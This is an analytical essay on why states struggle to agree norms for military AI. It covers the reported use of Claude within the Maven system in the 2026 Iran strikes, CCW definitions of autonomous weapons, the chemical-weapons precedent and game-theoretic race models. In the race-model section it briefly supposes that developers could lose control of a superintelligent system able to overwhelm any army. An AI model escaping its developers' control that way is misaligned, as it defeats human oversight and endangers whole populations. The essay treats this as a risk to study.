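# Why International Norms for AI Are Hard to Make: An All-Purpose Technology in Interstate Competition

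## International norms and AI as an all-purpose technology

International norms for artificial intelligence are shared expectations about how states should behave when they build, trade and use AI, above all in their armed forces. Governments have been trying to agree on such norms since the 2010s. Agreement is difficult largely because one AI model can translate letters, plan deliveries and rank targets, and rival states want all three capabilities.

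The American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, are a recent case. Olson (2026) points out in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that the same model that helps people draft marketing emails and find dinner recipes played a part in the attack. US Central Command used Claude, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Defense One (2026), a trade publication, cautions against picturing a chatbot in charge of a war, because Claude is one component of the Maven Smart System, a much larger data platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. With Maven's help, the US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report that The News carried as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). That figure shows the pace of the campaign but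 not how many of the targets software proposed.

The Pentagon's Maven system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the department's AI chief, quoted in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. More than 100,000 personnel now use it, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. China's official military news site, China Military Online (中国军网), has covered it under a headline that translates as "US military uses Maven system to drive intelligent transformation". China has similar plans, and its 2019 defence white paper championed "intelligentized warfare", as Csernatoni (2024) recounts in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI developer OpenAI, expect AI to reshape the balance of power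 among nations. A company has reasons to think its own product is momentous, but if governments share that belief, it will affect their diplomacy whether or not it is correct.

### Norms, treaties and customary law

Political scientists broadly agree that a norm is "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", as Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) put it in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. The word "appropriate" implies a judgment about how states ought to act, so a state that breaks a norm meets disapproval. Researchers can detect norms because states that break one tend to explain themselves. In the 1990s the United States argued that it still needed land mines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink took the argument as evidence that a norm against mines was forming, since without one the United States would not have had to justify using them.

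A norm need not be law. The two main forms of international law that matter here are treaties and customary law. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. Customary law needs no document. According to conclusions drafted by UN lawyers and annexed by the UN General Assembly to *Identification of customary international law* (2019), it requires a general practice that states follow out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not just habit, and a resolution of an international body cannot create it by itself.

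Suppose every navy has an officer approve each torpedo launch. If navies do this only because their software is poor, it is a habit. If they would think it disgraceful not to, it is a norm. If they also believe the law requires it, it is customary law, and if their states have signed a binding agreement to do it, it is a treaty obligation. The conduct looks the same in all four cases, but if one navy stops, other states' grounds for complaint depend on which case applies.

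States already use this distinction in their cyber security talks. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states use information technology, and the General Assembly called on members to be guided by them. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) explains that norms sit alongside international law and do not seek to prohibit what the law otherwise allows. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) covers the next round of talks, from 2021 to 2025, and found no state on record as explicitly opposing the eleven norms. Most delegations wanted to put them into practice. A smaller group, including Russia, Cuba and Iran, questioned their legitimacy or effectiveness and pressed for new norms or binding law. Some of the new proposals concerned AI. The two groups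 did not resolve their disagreement, and the permanent UN forum that took over in 2026 started from the same eleven norms.

### How a norm spreads, and what helps it

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. During emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a first group of states. If enough states accept the norm, a cascade follows, in which others adopt it quickly, often without domestic pressure, because their leaders want legitimacy and the good opinion of their peers. A norm is internalized when governments stop debating it and follow it as a matter of course, as with the immunity of medical staff in war. Many norms never get past emergence. The tipping point into a cascade rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters, because some are "critical", meaning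 that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why the tipping point comes when it does.

The campaign against anti-personnel land mines shows how quickly an international norm can spread. By May 1997 some 60 states, about a third of the world's total, supported a ban. France and Britain, both producers of mines, joined them in the middle of that year, and 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention in December (Delval and Rogers 2026, *Legality and Reality*). China, Russia and the United States stayed out, but the norm still spread, and the convention eventually had 166 members.

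In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, all citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. A norm cascade can evidently happen without the great powers, but it leaves members exposed to neighbours who never joined. This is a worse problem for military AI than it was for mines, because a norm on military AI would most need to change the conduct of the United States and China.

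In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) name three conditions that help a norm take hold. Adoptability is the extent to which key states can accept the norm given their interests and values. For military AI, governments weigh the advantage they expect from a system against their moral commitments, and consider which friends and adversaries have already agreed. Verifiability is whether others can establish that a state complies. They could examine the technical characteristics of its AI systems or monitor how its forces use them, but secrecy makes both harder. Enforceability is whether anyone can make states comply or impose consequences for a breach. The means include controls on chips, software and skilled people; limits that engineers build into the systems; and public condemnation, criminal trials and demands for reparation.

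These conditions can work against one another. Inspectors and penalties make states less willing to accept a norm, and the eleven cyber norms probably won wide assent in part because they came with neither. Finnemore and Sikkink add that a norm's content also matters, which the three conditions leave out. Clear and specific norms tend to do better than vague ones. So do norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially where a short chain of events connects the cause to the injury. That chain is very short for a land mine, which injures the person who steps on it, but long for targeting software. Defense One reported that questions about AI deepened after a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Photographs of the wreckage cannot show whether a program suggested the target or whether an officer had time to check it.

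### What makes a technology all-purpose

An all-purpose technology has many uses across the economy and the armed forces. Economists call it a "general-purpose technology", and *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) takes three defining traits from their work. First, the technology has great scope for continual improvement. Second, it is pervasive, which means that it has many kinds of use as well as many users. Screws are not pervasive in this sense, because nearly every industry uses them but only to fasten things together. Third, it has strong complementarities, which means that most of the benefit comes when other technologies change around it. For example, factories saved little energy when they merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners rebuilt them so that each machine had its own motor.

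Every all-purpose technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, but not every dual-use technology is all-purpose. Aircraft serve both airlines and air forces and have improved for a century, but an aircraft engine does only a few kinds of thing. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft for that reason, though they acknowledge that some scholars would include them. The distinction matters because AI's breadth makes norms harder to create, whereas dual use alone has not stopped states from making rules. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 and the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 both deal with the spread of dual-use technology.

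Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, describes AI as an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, a submarine or a tank. Engineers design a missile to damage a target. Image-recognition software identifies what is in a picture, and the task is the same for a holiday photo as for a frame of drone video. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which today's Maven system grew, applied such software to drone video. The Ottawa Convention can outlaw the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines because no civilian industry depends on them. Applying the same prohibitions to image recognition would also ban the software from photo albums and shops.

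Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces get the most from an all-purpose technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry. They cite Russia, whose military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but whose weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electrification as fully as Britain did. If AI follows the same pattern, a state that accepts broad limits on AI risks some of its industrial strength as well as its weapons.

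Ding and Dafoe also expect the military effects of AI to take a long time, as electrification took decades. Events since then somewhat weaken that forecast but don't refute it. In 2018 Horowitz described efforts to bring AI into armed forces as limited, and eight years later a single American system has more than 100,000 users. But the forecast is mainly about reorganising armies around AI, which is a bigger change than adopting a tool. Still, diplomats have less reason than they did in 2021 to expect the military effects to come as slowly as those of electricity.

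### AI across the military decision cycle

Military planners often describe fighting as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. AI is now used in each step.

Observing means collecting information. Maven draws on more satellite and surveillance data than analysts could read unaided. Orienting means making sense of that information, as Central Command does when it uses Claude for intelligence assessments and battle simulations. Deciding means choosing a course of action. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported on a system of software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The speed in the headline is a goal. Tucker also reported continuing concern about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

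To act is to carry out the decision, and the AI application here is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have fielded weapons that may fit this description, but outsiders often cannot tell whether they do. Sweijs and Romansky noted in 2024 how hard it was to establish whether systems used by Azerbaijan, Russia and Ukraine were autonomous.

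Diplomats have focused mostly on this last step. As Csernatoni observes, the UN has largely debated military AI in terms of autonomous weapons. Yet the uses at the first three steps all involve decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend actions to a human who decides. A rule that requires a human decision would not restrict these systems, even when the human has only a few seconds to choose from a machine-generated list.

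Most of the diplomacy takes place in three forums. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands first hosted in February 2023 in collaboration with South Korea, cover military AI more broadly and issue non-binding texts. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023.

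### Six challenges

The problem is usually described as one of an all-purpose technology caught up in competition between states. This description comes from Sweijs and Romansky, who compared 13 international initiatives on AI and list six challenges: AI is an all-purpose technology; its inputs are varied and hard to control; many different actors make, spread and use it; outsiders struggle to tell whether armed forces have used it; states regard it as crucial to competing with rivals, which feeds a security dilemma in which one state's precautions prompt others to arm; and it develops faster than governments can write policy.

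In 2024 Sweijs and Romansky wrote that all modern AI was still "narrow", meaning that no system could do everything a human can across all domains. That description is now out of date. In late 2026 a single general model writes software, proves mathematical theorems, interprets images and works through long tasks as an agent. This makes the first challenge they identified more serious. When each task needed its own system, negotiators could at least write a norm that named the system. Now the same trained model can do both a task that a norm permits and one that it forbids, and the difference may lie only in the instructions and data that a user supplies. Sweijs and Romansky advise negotiators to stop looking for a perfect definition of AI and to choose one that fits the aim of each norm and the situations it should cover.

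## Deciding what a norm on AI covers

Even a definition written for a single norm has to set a boundary on what the norm covers. Negotiators can draw that boundary by object (naming a kind of system), by function (describing what a system does without a human) or by purpose (stating the system's intended use). Any boundary covers some harmless things and misses some dangerous ones. Both errors are large for an all-purpose technology because so many of its uses share the same software.

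### Object, function and purpose

The Ottawa Convention bans a specific object, the anti-personnel mine, which a trained person can find in a depot, recognise and count. A similar ban on military use of neural networks, the trained mathematical structures behind most modern AI, would also stop military doctors from using them to help read scans. Yet it would not cover weapons that choose targets without modern AI. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone of the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals with simple tracking functions. Writing "AI" into the norm without defining it would not help either. People revise their idea of what counts as AI as the technology advances, so the norm's coverage would change without anyone amending it.

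A definition by function avoids naming the technology. The United States has described autonomous weapons to the UN as systems that identify, select and engage (attack) targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. This covers neural networks, a few hand-written rules, and any future technique that does the same job. Critics object that it could also cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which are decades old. It leaves out software that recommends a target to a person, even if the person always follows the recommendation. Although the Pentagon has an official definition, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found that its push to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommended an update.

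A norm based on purpose can distinguish between two armies that own identical software, which neither of the other approaches can do. But a norm against AI whose purpose is to support attacks would cover a program that checks a strike list for hospitals to protect patients. It would also miss any use that a government can describe as having another purpose.

### One model and four wordings

Suppose an army licenses a general model from a commercial developer and puts it to four uses. The model translates messages from allies and intercepted enemy radio. It plans deliveries of fuel and food. It ranks possible targets for an officer, who decides which ones to strike. A compressed copy also runs on board a drone and steers it over the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the link to its pilot.

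The table applies four possible norms to these uses.

| Wording | Translation | Supply planning | Target ranking | Final drone guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces may not use AI | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| States may not use autonomous weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, because an officer decides | Banned if the model picks the target; allowed if the pilot picked it |
| No one may use AI for the purpose of choosing targets | Allowed for allied messages; doubtful for intercepted ones that reveal where the enemy is | Allowed | Banned, if others can establish the purpose | Banned if the model picks the target and others can establish that it does |
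| A person must approve every strike | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, even if approval takes seconds | Allowed if the person approved that target; unclear if the person approved only an area |

The ban on military AI could cover all four uses in the example or none of them, depending on what "military AI" means. If it means any AI that armed forces use, the army could no longer use AI for translation or supply planning, so few governments would accept the ban. If it means AI built for armed forces, a commercial model falls outside the norm and all four uses are lawful.

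Under the ban on autonomous weapons, the drone's legality depends on whether the pilot or the model selected the target. If the pilot locks on to a particular truck before losing the link, the pilot has selected it and the model only tracks it. If the pilot sets the model to find any truck in the valley, the model selects the target. The drone carries the same model file in both cases and looks the same from the ground.

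Only a norm defined by an AI system's purpose prohibits target ranking while still allowing supply planning. Such a norm is also the easiest to evade on paper, since an army can call its target-ranking tool an aid to situational awareness.

A rule that a person must approve every strike is convenient because nobody has to define AI. It would apply to artillery too. But approval can mean very little. On the first day of the Iran campaign, US forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't show that anyone was hurried, because many officers work at once and may have approved some of the targets weeks before. Whether or not they were hurried, the campaign would comply with the rule as long as someone had approved each strike.

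### Banning a purpose: the chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a precedent for banning things by purpose. Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, Article II treats any toxic chemical, and any precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception holds only while the types and quantities fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A waterworks may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but an army that loads chlorine into shells has a chemical weapon. The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, which guide declarations and inspections, but the ban is not limited to those chemicals, so it already covers the use of any newly invented poison as a weapon.

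The condition about types and quantities lets outsiders infer intent from physical facts. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some ballpoint inks and is one chemical step away from mustard gas. A few drums at an ink factory are consistent with making ink, but several hundred tonnes next to a machine for filling shells suggest weapons production, even if the owner says the chemical is for ink.

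Software gives outsiders much less evidence of intent. The quantity of a trained model means almost nothing, because the model is easy to copy and one file can serve a single translator or a thousand drones. The type doesn't help either when one army translates with a file and another ranks targets with an identical one. Turning an ink ingredient into mustard gas requires a plant, which leaves residues, whereas an analyst may only need to type different instructions to turn a translator into a target-ranking tool. Those instructions would be evidence of intent, as would the drone footage on which engineers trained the model further and the software link between the model and a weapon, but most of this evidence sits on military networks that no foreign inspector can enter.

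Sweijs and Romansky report the view that rules on military AI cannot be modelled on the chemical and nuclear treaties. Its supporters argue that the inputs and uses of AI are harder to trace, that governments do not run all of its development, and that civilian and military applications overlap too much for a prohibition. Overlap seems the weakest of these reasons, because civilian and military chemistry also overlap, which is why the general purpose criterion bans chemicals by purpose. The difficulty of tracing is a much stronger reason, because enforcing a ban by purpose requires evidence of purpose.

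The European Union has used purpose in the opposite way, to keep military AI out of a law. The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters for general models because, under the Act's preamble, a system that a company sells for both civilian and military purposes stays within the law, though an army's military use of it is still exempt. If the developer in the example sold its model in the EU, the Act would place duties on the developer but none on the army for any of the four uses. One reason the preamble gives for the exemption is that public international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. In effect, the EU has left the question to international negotiations, which have not yet produced a binding agreement. Sweijs and Romansky nevertheless included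 the Act in their comparison because they think general rules on AI shape what states will come to regard as normal in the military domain.

### How the CCW experts characterise autonomous weapons

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts adopted a report by consensus, and its paragraph 25 characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), such a system combines one or more weapons with technological components "operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results while no human operator intervenes. The characterisation therefore defines these systems by what they can do, and the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) identifies its core as the capacity to select a target without a human.

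The phrase "capable of" settled a dispute over whether coverage should depend on a system's purpose. Some states wanted to cover only systems designed for autonomous killing. Ireland called that a loophole in the session on 31 August, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Four days later, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained that only what a system can do matters, not its intended purpose or primary function, according to a United Nations transcript. This is important for general models because nobody designs one chiefly to kill. Under a test based on design, a state could have cited the developer's stated purpose to argue that such a model wasn't covered.

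Paragraph 25 also covers the two drones in the example. According to in den Bosch, a system falls within the characterisation if people give it only a category of targets and it works out which objects to attack. It falls outside if the people planning the attack have themselves determined the specific targets, such as a particular formation. The drone sent to attack "any truck in the valley" is therefore within the characterisation, while the drone sent to attack a truck chosen by its pilot is not. The drones used in an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years ago also seem to fall within it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes the attack, in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers, as probably the first in which autonomous drones killed people. Their maker said that AI had identified the targets within a selected area: "We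 just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

Several states disliked the exclusion for targets that people have chosen. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer and farther a weapon flies. A formation that an officer identified an hour ago may since have surrendered or driven into a village. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland and Panama supported this.

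States also disagreed about the word "lethal". Panama objected that a definition limited to killing made little legal sense, because humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and protects their property. South Korea wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force. The compromise was to mention loss of life, to be read together with a sub-paragraph on effects. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December draft, shows that the sub-paragraph is meant to ensure that a system that can kill still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon when someone uses it only to wreck equipment.

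The words "operating together" may cause more trouble than the argument over lethality. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", meaning that the weapon needed them to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without a forecast. In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis for EJIL: Talk!, doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, paragraph 25 could cover any component capable of contributing. A general model used mostly to summarise reports could become part of a weapon for a few minutes. States might then have to give ordinary software the legal review that Article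 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires for new weapons.

China has proposed a much narrower definition. Its 2018 position paper for the CCW experts listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from their surroundings, expanding their abilities beyond what humans expect. A drone that hunts trucks by itself but accepts a recall signal would not qualify. It is hard to see why any army would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban on them would restrict China very little. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise a definition with the same requirement of unexpected self-improvement, because it excludes most systems that armed forces have deployed or soon will. China joined the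 consensus on the 2026 report and welcomed it, but did not have to give up its own definition, because paragraph 25 is a working characterisation that leaves future understandings open.

Decision-support systems fall outside both definitions, because an officer who picks a target from the software's list and orders the strike has intervened before the attack. One arguable exception under paragraph 25 is a system whose software can send a target straight to a weapon, with the officer's approval being a setting that a commander can switch off. Such a system is capable of killing without intervention, even if nobody has ever run it that way. A state could argue that it is covered, since in den Bosch stressed that capability decides the matter, though the system's owner would surely disagree.

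AI agents now supervise other agents, which raises the question of whether software could be the "operator" who intervenes. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons defines an operator as a person. Paragraph 25 requires a "human being", so an agent's approval would not count there either.

### Software that changes after testing

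Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in May 2025 that rules written for conventional autonomous weapons, most of which follow fixed instructions, overlook three properties of modern AI. These are opacity, which makes it hard to find out why a system made a particular decision; adaptivity, which means that its behaviour changes in response to new inputs; and drift, which means that its performance gets worse after deployment. They give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

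Such failures matter for a norm because most weapons rules assume that a test result lasts. Engineers who tested a Harpy could expect next year's Harpy to behave the same way. The Pentagon's directive covers AI-powered weapons and calls for fresh review after substantial changes to a model. But, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain, it does not define "substantial" or specify how often to re-examine a model that keeps learning.

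They propose closer oversight of any system that meets two criteria. Machine learning must be necessary for the system to work and must bring risks specific to AI, such as drift. At least one AI capability must also contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, "with or without human oversight". The test therefore considers both the technology and its use. They deliberately leave the Harpy to older rules. Because the test includes advice, it covers the decision-support systems that the CCW experts leave out. In the example, it would cover target ranking and the drone that picks its own target, and perhaps the translation of enemy messages. The test is broad, but systems that meet it face extra scrutiny rather than a ban, so a mistake about a borderline system matters less.

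The argument comes from a position paper that draws on documented systems and hypothetical scenarios. It does not measure how often fielded weapons fail in these ways, which outsiders could hardly do. Diplomats have since addressed some of its concerns. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes provisions in the July 2026 draft of the experts' report that call for tests in realistic and varied conditions and for systems that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. When presenting the final report, in den Bosch said that its measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the effects of these weapons in different circumstances. But the report is not binding, and it covers only weapons that fit paragraph 25, so it excludes an opaque, drifting model that advises an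 officer.

### New norms or existing law

Some governments think this drafting is unnecessary. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already obliges attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off attacks that would do excessive civilian harm. Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new treaty because they think this law is enough. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control them. Türkiye accepted the experts' report only on the understanding that it created no new obligations and would not become the basis of a treaty.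 Some scholars add that work on new norms diverts effort from applying existing ones, an argument that Sweijs and Romansky report but do not share.

Existing law also does not have to define which systems it covers, an advantage its defenders could emphasize more. Its duties fall on the people who plan and order attacks, whatever tools they use. An officer who chooses a target from a machine-ranked list must verify it, just as an officer using a paper map must. The law therefore already covers decision-support systems, which paragraph 25 leaves out, and will also cover new kinds of software.

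Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that a law about human decisions does not fit black-box weapons that adapt in real time to countless stimuli. This is partly right, because the law does not state how well a commander must understand a learning system before launching it. But existing law does apply to a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee. The experts' draft would have prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and the ICRC reads that as an application of the old ban on indiscriminate attacks.

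The ICRC wants to add limits that depend on the target. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops but is protected once it returns to civilian use. Because the bus looks the same, a weapon launched while it was carrying troops may still destroy it after that change. A tank does not become a civilian vehicle between launch and impact. Existing law already forbids hitting the civilian bus, so the new rule would add a margin of safety, but it would also forbid some strikes that are lawful today. Earlier drafts contained the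 restriction to military objects, but the July 2026 draft did not.

Austria's delegate argued for new rules, warning that without common ones, states will each interpret the law in their own way and weaken it. Russia wants to leave the forms of human control to each state, which would produce that variation, though Russia considers it a merit. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the experts' text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's review conference in November did not agree on a clear mandate to start negotiations.

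The two sides are closer on the law than they sound in their speeches. Both accept that an officer who has only a minute to check a machine's recommendation must still verify the target. They differ over whether states should agree in advance on when a minute is not enough time to do so.

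## Why rivals hesitate to restrain themselves

A government may accept that one minute is too short to check a target and still refuse to promise its officers more time, because a rival's officers might take only thirty seconds. Two governments acting in good faith can therefore both prefer restraint and still fail to reach it.

### The security dilemma

Many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of this problem. People can put bars on their windows without endangering others, but states have fewer harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same ships could seize Germany's trade and colonies. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, thought that only the German fleet was a threat, since no naval victory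 would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British navy also threatened Germany, whether Britain intended it or not.

The dilemma persists because no authority above states can enforce a bargain between them. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so a state has to consider how a friendly neighbour's later governments could use their weapons.

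A British army memo of 1903 applied this reasoning to railways, which are dual-use. Britain and Russia could each build a line to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the military advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. The memo therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

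Military AI creates the same difficulty. A program that finds tanks in satellite images can warn a defender of an invasion or show an invader where the defender's tanks are. Jervis expected the dilemma to ease when outsiders can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, but they usually can't with this kind of software.

Governments make matters worse when they assume their rivals know they mean no harm. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a state planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was an admission of guilt. But governments can also make the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom concessions could satisfy, and Jervis thinks that exaggerated sensitivity to the security dilemma can lead governments into this error.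 A rival may build up its AI out of fear or because it is planning an attack.

### Two games with one number changed

Game theory helps show when fear alone is enough to prevent restraint. Suppose two states each choose whether to race to field an AI system or to restrain themselves. With illustrative payoffs, each state gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. A state that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0. The games compared here differ only in what a state gets by racing against a restrained rival.

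| What the state does | Payoff if the rival restrains itself | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains itself (either game) | 3 | 0 |
| Races (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Races (trust dilemma) | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. It yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Being more confident that the rival will restrain itself doesn't change this. If *p* is the probability that it will, restraint yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is always 1 more. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both restrained themselves.

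In the trust dilemma, restraint is still worth 3*p*, but racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above 50 percent. At 60 percent, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40 percent, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. Each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so a rumour of a secret programme can start a race that neither side wanted.

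Jervis calls this game the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that another will run after a rabbit does better to chase one himself.

Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and the trust dilemma shows how much a safety margin matters. Suppose a restrained state could catch up fairly quickly, so its payoff from facing a racer alone is 0.5 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice if *p* is above a third. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb reasoned this way, believing that the United States could survive a Soviet lead.

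Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can have reason to cooperate if the game repeats. Suppose that after each round there is a 50 percent chance of another, and that a state which races once faces a racing rival ever after. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6. Racing at once is worth less, 4 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 5. But if the rival takes an extra round to notice, the racing state can get 4 twice, and the expected total rises to 6.5. Cooperation between rivals thus depends on how fast each can detect a breach, and monitoring AI has drawbacks of its own.

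### Which game AI resembles

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all mental tasks, would be a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage and that other states know it. If so, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous for the racer. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. If the developers lost control of a system that could overwhelm any army, their own country would be unable to defend itself against it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the country's democratic institutions.

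In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it shows restraint while the other races. The arithmetic used above then favours restraint when *p* is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why they believe verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. However, the result depends heavily on the 10, which is an assumption about how terrible a race would be.

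One of their examples shows how a government could share their fears and race anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. An agreement would have to persuade them that the chance of China building it had fallen below 10 percent.

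In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model that can produce either game. Two countries race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a cautious or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control. Two cautious countries are equally likely to come first, but a cautious country whose rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*.

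A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its own chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. If coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*, the country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also brings a shared loss of *c*. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, mutual caution becomes stable and the game is a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. A shared loss of 1 then produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared loss of 4 produces a trust dilemma.

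Once the rival has accelerated, though, a country incurs *c* whatever it does, and it gains by accelerating too. A shared danger can therefore make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the model, both countries also have the same information and view of the risks. In practice, one government may think the danger is small while its rival thinks it is enormous, and the cautious government then can't rely on the other to see that racing is a mistake.

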